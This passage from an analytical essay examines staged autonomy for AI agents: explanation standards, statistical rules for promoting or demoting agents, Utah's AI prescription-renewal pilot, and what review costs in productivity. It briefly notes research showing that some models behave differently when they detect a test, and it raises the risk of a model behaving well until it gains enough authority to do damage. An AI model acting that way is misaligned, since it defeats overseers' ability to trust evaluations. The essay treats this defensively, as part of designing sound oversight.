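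Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) go further, arguing in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that existing methods can't reliably explain decisions about individual patients. A coloured map on a chest X-ray may show which area influenced a model, but not what the model found there. A doctor who sees colour over the diseased part of the lung may be reassured, without good reason, that the model recognised the disease. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, though they accept that explanations can help developers examine a system as a whole.

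The experiments support their worry about false comfort, particularly the rise in confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer. But a performance test can go out of date, because a shop might change its agent's model, instructions and tools within a month, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. Some explanations are also more useful than a coloured map. If the agent writes that the kettle arrived on Tuesday, the employee can look up the delivery, so the statement helps even if it leaves out part of what influenced the agent.

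The shop also owes customers an explanation, however accurate the agent is. Suppose 99.9% of its refund refusals are correct. A customer who is wrongly refused can't challenge the decision unless she knows what it was based on. A customer who is correctly refused also benefits from knowing the reason, because she can then judge whether another photo would change the result. EU law already recognises a claim to an explanation for some decisions, but the moral argument applies to refunds too.

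Supporters of the performance view can reply that a false reason is worse than none, because the customer may waste her appeal on something that never mattered. The shop can meet this objection by giving its own reasons instead of the agent's. It should tell her which rule it applied and which facts it relied on, and send the refusal only if an employee is willing to defend both. These reasons don't show why the agent refused her, and it might have treated her differently because of her name. To find out, the shop has to give the agent complaints that are identical except for the name.

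A graduated scheme should require evidence of performance in every tier, because good explanations can't make up for a high error rate. It should also require explanations where a particular person will use them. For example, a customer can't learn from a low error rate why the shop refused her.

### A partial precedent in aviation

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes three levels of AI that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has set out. Level 1 AI assists people by gathering and analysing information. Level 2 covers collaboration between people and AI, including making decisions and carrying them out. Level 3 covers more autonomous or fully autonomous systems.

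EASA's guidance on machine learning addresses the first two levels but gives no standard for a Level 3 system. The agency lists explainability among its foundation concepts, next to "learning assurance" and ethics-based assessment. This is a useful precedent for setting requirements by level of automation and for making explainability one of them, but it doesn't establish that a higher level needs a fuller explanation.

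Greater autonomy changes who needs an agent's explanation and when, so the amount required should not necessarily increase with autonomy. An employee who approves each refund needs the explanation beforehand. Once the agent issues refunds alone, nobody reads anything until a customer complains or an auditor checks a sample. A complete record of the agent's actions then matters more than a persuasive paragraph.

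### A standard for each tier

The shop could set the following minimum. Any stricter legal duty takes priority.

| Tier | What the software records | Reasons, and who gets them | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the agent acts alone | The request, data and tools used, amount, recipient, and version of the model and rules | None in advance. The customer gets the rule and the facts on request. | An auditor can reconstruct a random sample of actions without asking the agent |
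| 2: a person approves | All of the above, plus the agent's full stated reasons, what the approver saw, and their decision | Before the action, the approver gets the main facts with links to the evidence, any assumptions, and anything the agent couldn't find. If the shop refuses a request, the customer gets its reasons and a way to challenge them. | Explanations help reviewers catch errors, and matched cases reveal no hidden influence |
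| 3: the agent can't act | Any attempt the agent makes, and any analysis it prepares for staff | The employee who decides gives their own reasons to anyone affected | Before the action can move to Tier 2, the explanations pass the Tier 2 test on proposals that nobody carries out |

For the cracked kettle, the Tier 2 explanation might be "The kettle has a crack at the base of the handle (photo 1). It was delivered Tuesday (order record). The customer mentions a promised refund, but I found no record of one." The employee can check each part in seconds. The last sentence matters most because readers are bad at noticing omissions. The agent may still leave it out, so the software should run its own search for the promise and add the result.

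Tier 1 requires no written reasons. If the agent had to justify every £15 refund, it would produce thousands of paragraphs that nobody read, and staff might get used to skipping them. The shop still needs the record so it can investigate a cluster of small, suspicious refunds.

### An acceptance test for explanations

The Tier 2 standard needs a test that measures how many errors people catch, because their opinions are a poor guide. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw one kind of expert-written explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, even though explanations hadn't significantly improved accuracy. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers corrected only 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

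The shop could run the test as follows:

1. Pick 100 past refund proposals, 20 of which were wrong. Two experienced employees establish the right answer for each.
2. Retrieve the explanations the agent wrote at the time, without improving them.
3. Assign 20 reviewers at random to two groups of ten. Both groups see the complaint, the order, the photo and the proposed refund, but only one sees the explanations.
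4. Have every reviewer approve or reject all 100 proposals, without telling them how many are wrong.
5. Compare how many errors each group catches, how many correct proposals it rejects and how long it takes.

Suppose reviewers without explanations catch an average of 9 of the 20 errors (45%), and reviewers with explanations catch 14 (70%). With one reviewer in each group, a gap this large would occur about one time in five even if the explanations did nothing. With ten in each group, and catch rates that typically vary by 15 points from one reviewer to another, the true improvement is probably between 11 and 39 points.

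The catch rate isn't enough by itself, because a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Total accuracy is even more misleading. The table shows some possible results. Its last column assumes that in real work 2% of proposals are wrong, a missed error costs £300, and rejecting a correct proposal costs £5 in extra work.

| What reviewers see | Errors caught, of 20 | Correct proposals rejected, of 80 | Right decisions, of 100 | Cost per 1,000 real proposals |
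|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9 | 12 | 77 | £4,035 |
| Explanation that helps them judge | 14 | 12 | 82 | £2,535 |
| Explanation that persuades them to approve | 6 | 4 | 82 | £4,445 |
| Explanation that makes them suspicious | 14 | 32 | 62 | £3,760 |

The helpful and persuasive explanations both lead to 82 right decisions, but more than twice as many errors get through with the persuasive one. Bansal and colleagues warn about this pattern, which a shop that measured only accuracy would miss. The persuasive explanation prevents so many needless rejections that it would still be cheaper than no explanation if a missed error cost less than about £163. Above that amount, it would be more expensive.

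The helpful explanation saves £1.50 per proposal. If reviewers cost £18 an hour, it must add less than five minutes to each review to be worth using. The shop should choose its pass mark before it sees any results. It might require the catch rate to rise by at least 10 percentage points, with no more than two extra correct proposals rejected per 80 and no fall in the catch rate for the most serious errors.

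The choice of errors can distort the result, because the shop knows only about past errors that somebody noticed, and these may be easier to catch than the rest. The shop can look for others by rechecking a random sample of approved refunds. The test should also include cases where the explanation sounded convincing or left out the decisive fact. Reviewers may also look harder in a test where one proposal in five is wrong than in ordinary work where one in fifty is. This affects both groups, but it makes their catch rates unreliable predictors of how they would do in ordinary work.

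If the explanations fail, the shop can shorten them, link each claim to its evidence and test them again on different cases. It shouldn't ask for longer explanations. If they pass, the result applies only to that kind of refund, that explanation format and that version of the agent.

Passing the test with approvers also doesn't show that the agent is ready to act alone, since approvers would no longer see its proposals. Before letting it act alone, the shop should repeat the test with the people who will audit the refunds afterwards, giving them only the records they will have during an audit.

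## When to promote, hold or demote an agent

An agent can explain its decisions well and still be wrong too often, so a company also needs a record of the agent's decisions before promoting it, which means letting it take another class of actions on its own. The greater the loss a mistake would cause, the longer that record needs to be. The company also needs rules for when to hold the agent at its current level and when to demote it, which means taking authority back.

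### Five stages of trial

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants it to pay invoices on which an error would cost $5,000. It can collect evidence in five stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the company can learn | What it can't learn yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests | Processes old invoices in a copy of the payment system | Whether the agent repeats mistakes that staff already know about | How it handles current suppliers and current frauds |
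| 2. Shadow mode | Proposes payments on live invoices, while clerks do the real work | How often it differs from the clerks, and who was right | What it would do after its own actions had taken effect |
| 3. Action with approval | Pays once a clerk approves | Whether its payments work in practice | How it does when nobody checks first |
| 4. Action alone, with sampled audit | Pays alone up to a limit, and staff recheck a random sample | Its error rate without a clerk to catch mistakes | How it does above the limit |
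| 5. A wider limit | Pays larger invoices alone | The same, for larger invoices | How it does above the new limit |

Shadow mode shows how the agent handles current work and takes little extra work to run, because clerks are paying the invoices anyway. When the agent and a clerk disagree, the clerk may be wrong, so a third person should settle the disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. That person should also recheck some cases where the two agreed, since both may have trusted the same forged invoice.

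Shadow mode works less well for tasks with several steps. If the agent proposes asking a supplier for a missing order number, nobody sends the question, so the company never sees what the agent would have done with the reply.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a similar path from "assisted agents" to "governed autonomy", with each step based on demonstrated reliability. Its example of an email agent is an illustration, not a trial. The paper gives no thresholds, so a company has to work out for itself how much reliability is enough.

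### How many clean cases a step needs

If an agent gets a fraction p of cases wrong and its errors are independent, the chance that it completes n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. When p is 2% and n is 150, that chance is about 5%, so an agent that gets more than 2% of cases wrong would complete 150 cases without an error less than one time in twenty.

If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The bound is therefore about 2% after 150 error-free cases and 0.1% after 3,000.

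The rate the company needs depends on the loss, L. In the invoice example, a review costs $5 and catches 60% of errors, so the agent should act alone only if p is below 5/(0.6 × L):

| Loss from an error | Error rate needed to act alone | Clean cases that support it |
|---|---|---|
| $417 | 2% | 150 |
| $5,000 | 0.17% | 1,800 |
| $50,000 | 0.017% | 18,000 |
| $2 million | 0.0004% | 720,000 |

The company needs good evidence before it lets the agent pay $5,000 invoices, even with approval. Clerks miss two errors in five, so using the agent with review is better than not using it only if p is below 0.25%. Showing this takes 1,200 clean cases, which the company has to collect in shadow mode before the agent pays any large invoices.

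A company that receives ten $50,000 invoices a week would need almost 35 years to collect 18,000 of them, so it would do better to reduce the loss or leave those invoices to its clerks.

A case counts as clean only if someone has established the right answer. If the company knows only that clerks approved 1,800 payments without a correction, and the clerks catch 60% of errors, the record supports an error rate of 0.28%, not 0.17%. The company would need 3,000 such approvals to support 0.17%. Once the agent acts alone, only audited payments count. If the agent makes 2,000 payments a month and staff audit 5% of them, it will take 18 months to audit 1,800.

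An error needn't end the trial, but the company then needs more cases to support the same rate:

| Errors found | Cases needed to support 2% | Cases needed to support 0.17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 240 | 2,850 |
| 2 | 315 | 3,780 |
| 3 | 390 | 4,650 |

A short trial that allows no errors will often fail a good agent. An agent that makes one error in 2,000 payments has less than a third of the error rate the company could accept, but it has only a 41% chance of completing 1,800 cases without an error. It has a 79% chance of passing a trial of 4,650 cases that allows three errors. The company should choose the number of cases and the permitted errors in advance, because extending the trial until the figures look good gives an unreliable agent repeated chances to pass by luck.

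### Why step accuracy misleads

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a 20-step task in which each step succeeds 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the whole task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete 98% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.9% of the steps right.

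Alenezi calls this 36% figure an upper bound in practice, because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation can also make whole tasks more reliable than the formula predicts. If 5% of invoices are unreadable, and the agent fails all 20 steps on those and none on the rest, it gets 95% of steps right and also 95% of invoices. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes would also get more than 36% of invoices right.

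The company can't tell from the step rate which of these situations it is in, so it should count each invoice as one case, however many steps the agent took. It should also count a correct payment as a failure if the agent did something unauthorised along the way, such as opening payroll records.

### Why a low-stakes record may not carry over

The 3/n rule assumes that the cases in the trial resemble the ones the agent will face afterwards. A company that starts the agent on small invoices and then raises the limit changes the cases, so it needs further evidence before relying on the earlier record.

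Large invoices may be harder because they can involve staged payments and disputed deliveries, while a $50 invoice for printer paper has one line. If only 60 of the agent's 1,800 clean cases were large invoices, they show only that its error rate on large invoices is probably below 5%. The company should run the agent in shadow mode on large invoices, count those results separately and include difficult invoices from previous years.

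Errors may also be correlated, in which case 1,800 invoices provide less evidence than 1,800 independent ones would. Suppose 30 suppliers sent 60 invoices each. An agent that can read one invoice from a supplier can probably read the other 59. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If r is 0.1, the 1,800 invoices provide as much evidence as about 260 independent ones, which support an error rate of just over 1%. Invoices from new suppliers would add more evidence than further invoices from the same 30. The company can also introduce a fault that affects many payments, such as a wrong exchange rate, into a test copy of the system and count how many payments go out before anyone notices.

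Larger payments also attract more determined attackers, and a clean record from a period without attacks doesn't show how the agent would handle one. The company should hire skilled people to try to make the agent pay them, and offer a reward that reflects the new limit. An average error rate is a poor pass mark for this test, because an attacker needs only one method that works. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which a single unauthorised tool call in any adversarial test blocks the release of a new version.

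Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues showed that some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result in an offline test is weak evidence of how an agent will use real authority. Shadow mode gives better evidence, provided the invoices and tool responses look the same to the agent as they will once it has that authority.

The company can also plant test cases in ordinary work, as the AWS design does in a small share of traffic. If the agent does much better on planted cases than on audited real payments, it may be recognising the planted ones, and the company should give their results less weight. A good record can't rule out the possibility that a model will behave well only until it has enough authority to do serious damage, so the company should keep a firm cap on losses however good the record is.

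An agent's record applies only to the version that produced it. Alenezi points out that the provider may update an agent's model, and that performance can decline as the work changes even if the agent doesn't. The AWS design reruns its tests whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. The company should also rerun them when the model changes, and ask its supplier to keep the old version available until the tests are done.

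A new version doesn't always have to start over. The company can run it on the 1,800 recorded invoices and have staff check every decision that differs from the old version's. If only 12 differ, the check takes a morning. The new version should then spend some time in shadow mode, because staff can't tell from old invoices how it handles new ones.

### Frameworks with rules for promotion and demotion

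Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out explicit rules for changing an agent's level. They judge each skill separately, so an agent could pay invoices alone while still needing approval for emails to suppliers. It begins by only observing. It then produces drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. A person can authorise the move from observing to drafting after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion has to meet these conditions:

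- People corrected a smaller share of its latest batch of work than of the batch three earlier.
- The latest correction rate is below a set maximum.
- If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough of the latest work reaches the required score.
- A person has recorded their authorisation.

Demotion needs no authorisation. The software lowers the agent's level if the correction rate gets too high or the work becomes too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Promotion is harder than demotion because a premature promotion could cost the invoice company $5,000 per error, while a needless demotion costs it $5 per review.

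The first condition is a poor one. Read literally, it would block an agent that had never needed a correction, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The maximum correction rate is the useful condition, but it depends on reviewers actually checking the agent's work. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers notice.

The two researchers haven't tested the promotion rules. They present their pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had one AI model score another's answers. When the prompts changed topic, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different method of generating answers restored it. The researchers report no promotions or demotions. Both work for a company called Pheo.

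Shajari focuses more on how authority should change between formal reviews. Under Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization, an agent's authority depends on evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions, and it can't exceed a ceiling set by the person in charge. When a new model or a market disruption undermines that evidence, the agent's authority shrinks, perhaps from live trading to recommendations only. New evidence can restore it.

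The framework also covers actions that are already under way. Suppose a trading agent gets permission for an order, and its limit falls while the order is in a queue. The software gives each change in authority a new version number, so it can detect that the permission is out of date and reject the order. The invoice company needs the same check, or payments the agent queued before a demotion will still go out afterwards.

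Shajari tested this framework only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests covered reducing and restoring authority and rejecting outdated orders. They are evidence that the software can work in one field, but Shajari doesn't claim they show that it prevents harmful behaviour in general.

The AWS design gives specific numbers, which makes its weaknesses easier to see. It scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, with accuracy making up 25% of the score. An agent that stays above 96 gets full access and is audited only afterwards. But 50 actions without an error only show that the error rate is probably below about 6%, and a 6% rate is far too high for a $5,000 invoice. An agent could even get 15% of its tasks wrong and still qualify if it scored perfectly on everything else. The design sets a separate minimum for safety, so a good average can't hide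 a dangerous result. AWS offers the numbers as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is running a staged trial in which mistakes could injure people. In January 2026, an agent from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it covered 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

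A patient proves their identity and sends a photo of the pill bottle or label. The agent compares it with prescription records and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The state set these limits before the trial began.

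The three phases are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had in fact signed the previous October:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
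| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The second phase is a useful addition to the five stages above. The agent acts without prior approval, but physicians still check all its work, so the state doesn't have to judge its performance from a sample.

Published accounts of the thresholds differ. At the launch, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office changed the original rule, so each group of medications now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the office must still approve the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires a review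 of all of them. A 10% check would be a much weaker test. If two renewals in 1,000 were wrong, a full review would include both, while a random 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one.

The change to separate groups partly solves the transfer problem, because a good record on allergy tablets no longer helps the agent qualify to renew blood thinners on its own. But the groups may still be too broad, because the agreement puts flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, in the same cardiovascular class as common cholesterol drugs. The state has since removed flecainide from the list.

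Even 250 renewals without a harmful error would support only the claim that the harmful error rate is no higher than 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. That rate might be acceptable for a vitamin supplement but not for a drug that could kill the wrong patient. The agreement also names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The office says its clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before they can advance. It should publish that number before the results come in, because otherwise it could justify almost any decision afterwards.

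### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended a renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reports. The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

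These results are encouraging, but they don't measure how often a renewal would have harmed someone. The second physician saw only the disagreements, so that review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If the first physician approved a bad renewal, it still counted as agreement. The physicians also relied on information the agent had gathered, so they might not have noticed a question it failed to ask. They worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

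The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as with each other. Reviewers' agreement with each other is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because competent physicians differ. Under the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish this comparison every quarter. A company that compares its invoice agent with clerks could have two clerks handle some of the same invoices independently, to measure how often the clerks agree.

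After about three months, a status report on the office's page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its agent and physicians disagreed. An outside team that tried to make the system fail found potential vulnerabilities. The office considered serious harm to typical users unlikely, but that judgment doesn't cover people trying to get drugs dishonestly.

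In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first phase. That addressed the immediate risk but not the risk of the later phases. The American College of Physicians objects to any renewal without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse. That chance could be lost even if the agent renews the drug correctly.

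Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to a tool after it has been adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's leaders have told Fierce Healthcare that they could tune the system to approve more renewals and that they hope to add drugs. Either change should require new evidence. The office says it isn't in a hurry to make the agent less cautious.

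The agent was still in the first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported these results. The pilot is therefore evidence that a regulator can hold an agent at the approval stage while it collects data, but not yet of what happens when the agent acts alone. Either side can end the agreement at any time, but the three-phase plan has no trigger for returning the agent to an earlier phase.

### Demotion triggers and who decides

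A company should write its demotion triggers before it promotes an agent, when nobody yet depends on the faster service. The invoice company might use these:

| Trigger | Immediate response | What would restore the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a forbidden action, or an attacker manipulates it | Stop the agent | A fix for the cause, then a new adversarial test |
| Audits find a severe error, or too many ordinary ones | Return that class of payment to approval | A new set of clean cases |
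| Someone changes the model, prompt or tools | Return to shadow mode | A comparison with the old version, then new cases |
| A new kind of invoice appears, for instance from another country | Require approval for that kind | Clean cases of that kind |
| Logs or audits are missing | Allow no promotion, and require approval if the gap continues | Complete records |

Staff need to decide how many errors should trigger a demotion. Suppose they audit 300 payments a month and the acceptable error rate is 0.17%, which is an average of half an error a month. At that rate, three or more errors would occur by chance in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once every six years. If the true rate rose to 2%, staff would have a 94% chance of finding at least three errors in the first month. Three errors is therefore a reasonable trigger for demotion, and two might justify an investigation. A severe error should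 trigger a demotion by itself, because waiting for two more would mean more losses.

The standard for regaining a level should be stricter than the one for keeping it. In the AWS design, an agent loses a level when its score drops below the bottom of that level's range, but it must score five points above the bottom to return. This prevents an agent near the boundary from moving up and down every few days. The design also rightly lowers an agent's safety score as operators reject more of its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. However, a lack of rejections is a poor reason to promote an agent.

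After a demotion, someone has to find the cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish three possibilities: the agent has got worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the scoring standard has changed. If the company has started paying suppliers early to get a discount, for example, the agent's "errors" may be correct under the old policy. The agent then needs new instructions, and rolling it back to an earlier version wouldn't help.

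Software should demote the agent, because a faulty agent can make many payments before a manager responds. The company should limit the demotion to the affected class of payments where possible. Otherwise, anyone could stop all the company's payments by sending it a few obvious forgeries.

The person who answers for the losses should decide on promotion. The team that wants faster payments and the supplier that sells the agent both have a reason to read the evidence generously. In Utah, a company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. The office also expects companies to publish the date of each phase change and the results that led to it. The invoice company could similarly record the agent's version, the number of audited cases, the errors, the new limit and who approved it. Any clerk should be able to stop the agent,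 but only the person who answers for the losses should be able to restore its authority.

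## What staged autonomy costs in productivity

Every trial, audit and approval in a graduated scheme uses time that the agent was supposed to save. The costs fall on different people:

| Cost | What causes it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | People check actions before or after the agent takes them | The reviewers, who may still have all their other work, and the company that pays them |
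| Waiting | Actions stay on hold until someone approves them | Customers and colleagues who need the result |
| Logging and testing | The company stores records, runs trials and pays for models that check other models | Usually the team that runs the agent |
| Benefits forgone | The agent could do a job well but doesn't yet have permission | The company, and anyone who would have got a faster or better service |

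Testing is the easiest of these to price. The invoice company needed 1,800 clean cases before its agent could pay $5,000 invoices alone. Checking them at five minutes per case takes 150 hours, which costs $9,000 at $60 an hour. Forgone benefits are the hardest to price because nobody sees the work an agent would have done. Anthropic's view that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise implies that these benefits exist, but not how large they are.

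The managers who decide how much review to require often don't do the reviewing. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 47% of midlevel managers and staff without management duties said AI had put some kind of strain on them, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The strains include stress, mental fatigue and too much AI output, so the figures don't measure the burden of review alone.

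### Review as a bottleneck

The most detailed evidence on review comes from software development. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group to account for company-wide trends.

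By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that AI caused a 46% increase at the level of use reached by then. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed as a result:

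| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly twice as many were approved without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same developers.

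The share of changes that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the reviews that stopped had been catching very little, in which case the company saved time and lost almost nothing. But these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that nobody understands, and He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop. People stopped reviewing some changes because there were too many of them, whereas a graduated scheme would require evidence that those particular changes were safe to leave unreviewed.

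Public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. For people who run fleets of agents, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

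*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made with AI received no explicit review before closing. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. A graduated scheme would give newcomers the closest review.

### From more code to more output

Faster work at one stage may add little to what a company finally delivers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's records of their AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to unattended agents, increased saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (the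 packaged versions that users can install) by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that code and human effort matter equally and human effort stays fixed. If developers write x times as much code, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

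output = (½x⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times the earlier level. Twice as much code then raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

This is a reason to spend less human effort on reviews that achieve nothing. But removing an approval step won't help much if the delay is in deciding what to build or finding users. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They had little direct evidence on software quality and no data on software that companies build for their own use.

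Company finances show a similar gap. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Eight in ten of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who attributed any effect on operating earnings to AI stayed at 37%. These are unaudited opinions, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Earnings could also fail to rise for many reasons besides review, such as the cost of the models. One respondent in five said operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI.

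Studies disagree even on whether AI makes individual developers faster. He et al. cite experiments in which AI sped up isolated tasks by 21% to 56%, and another study in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with it.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an agent that gained authority in stages with one that had full authority from the start. They show that human review can become a bottleneck, but they can't show how much of the lost output a graduated scheme would recover, or how many extra failures unrestricted agents would cause.

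Yan's experiment comes closer, because one group had to decide on all 18 actions and another only on those that a model referred to them. The first group took 142 seconds. The second saw only 10 prompts but still took 120 seconds. Cutting the prompts by 44% saved only 16% of the time, because people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The group with the model let slightly more unrequested actions through, but the screening didn't cause this, because the model had sent all seven to a person.

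The permissions in that experiment didn't change as evidence built up. A full test would randomly assign similar work to staged and unstaged agents for several months, then compare the value of the finished work after subtracting the cost of review and failures.

### A month of tickets

Until someone runs that test, a company can estimate the costs from its own figures. Suppose an IT department gets 10,000 tickets a month, split 60/30/10 across three tiers as at Dayos, and leaves the top tier to people. A review takes five minutes and costs $5. As in the invoice example, the agent gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. An error costs $50 in the lowest tier and $600 in the middle tier. Audits of the lowest tier come too late to prevent a loss.

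| How staff review the other 9,000 tickets | Hours | Cost of review | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every ticket | 750 | $45,000 | $16,800 | $61,800 |
| Review the middle tier and audit 5% of the lowest | 275 | $16,500 | $20,400 | $36,900 |
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | $42,000 | $42,000 |

Compared with reviewing everything, the tiered arrangement saves 475 hours, worth $28,500, but adds $3,600 in losses. It also reduces waiting. If the department has three reviewers who can each spend 150 hours a month on this work, reviewing every ticket would add 3,600 tickets to the backlog each month. The tiered arrangement needs fewer than two reviewers.

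The saving would disappear if errors in the lowest tier were frequent or expensive enough. With an error rate of p and a loss of L per error, going without review there adds 6,000 × p × 0.6 × L to the losses. That equals $28,500 when pL is about $7.92:

| Loss from an error in the lowest tier | Error rate at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|
| $20 | 40% |
| $50 | 16% |
| $100 | 7.9% |
| $400 | 2.0% |
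| $1,000 | 0.8% |

With $50 errors, the agent would have to be wrong eight times as often as expected. Putting tickets in the wrong tier is a bigger danger. If 500 of the 6,000 tickets were requests for access to confidential files, and each error on them cost $5,000, those tickets would add $30,000 in losses.

The advantage over reviewing nothing is much smaller, at $5,100, and depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they caught less than about 46%, reviewing nothing would be cheaper. A company that hasn't measured its reviewers' catch rate therefore doesn't know whether its approval points are worth their cost.

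### Ways to reduce the cost of oversight

A department can reduce the cost of review without exposing itself to larger losses.

**Batch review** lets staff approve one plan for a group of similar tickets. If the 3,000 middle-tier tickets fall into groups of ten with the same cause, and each group takes 20 minutes to review, the work takes 100 hours instead of 250. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reviewing plans before the agent carries them out as one response to the strain on action-by-action approval. However, a mistaken approval now affects ten tickets, so the department should limit the total loss that any group could cause. Urgent tickets shouldn't have to wait for a group to fill up.

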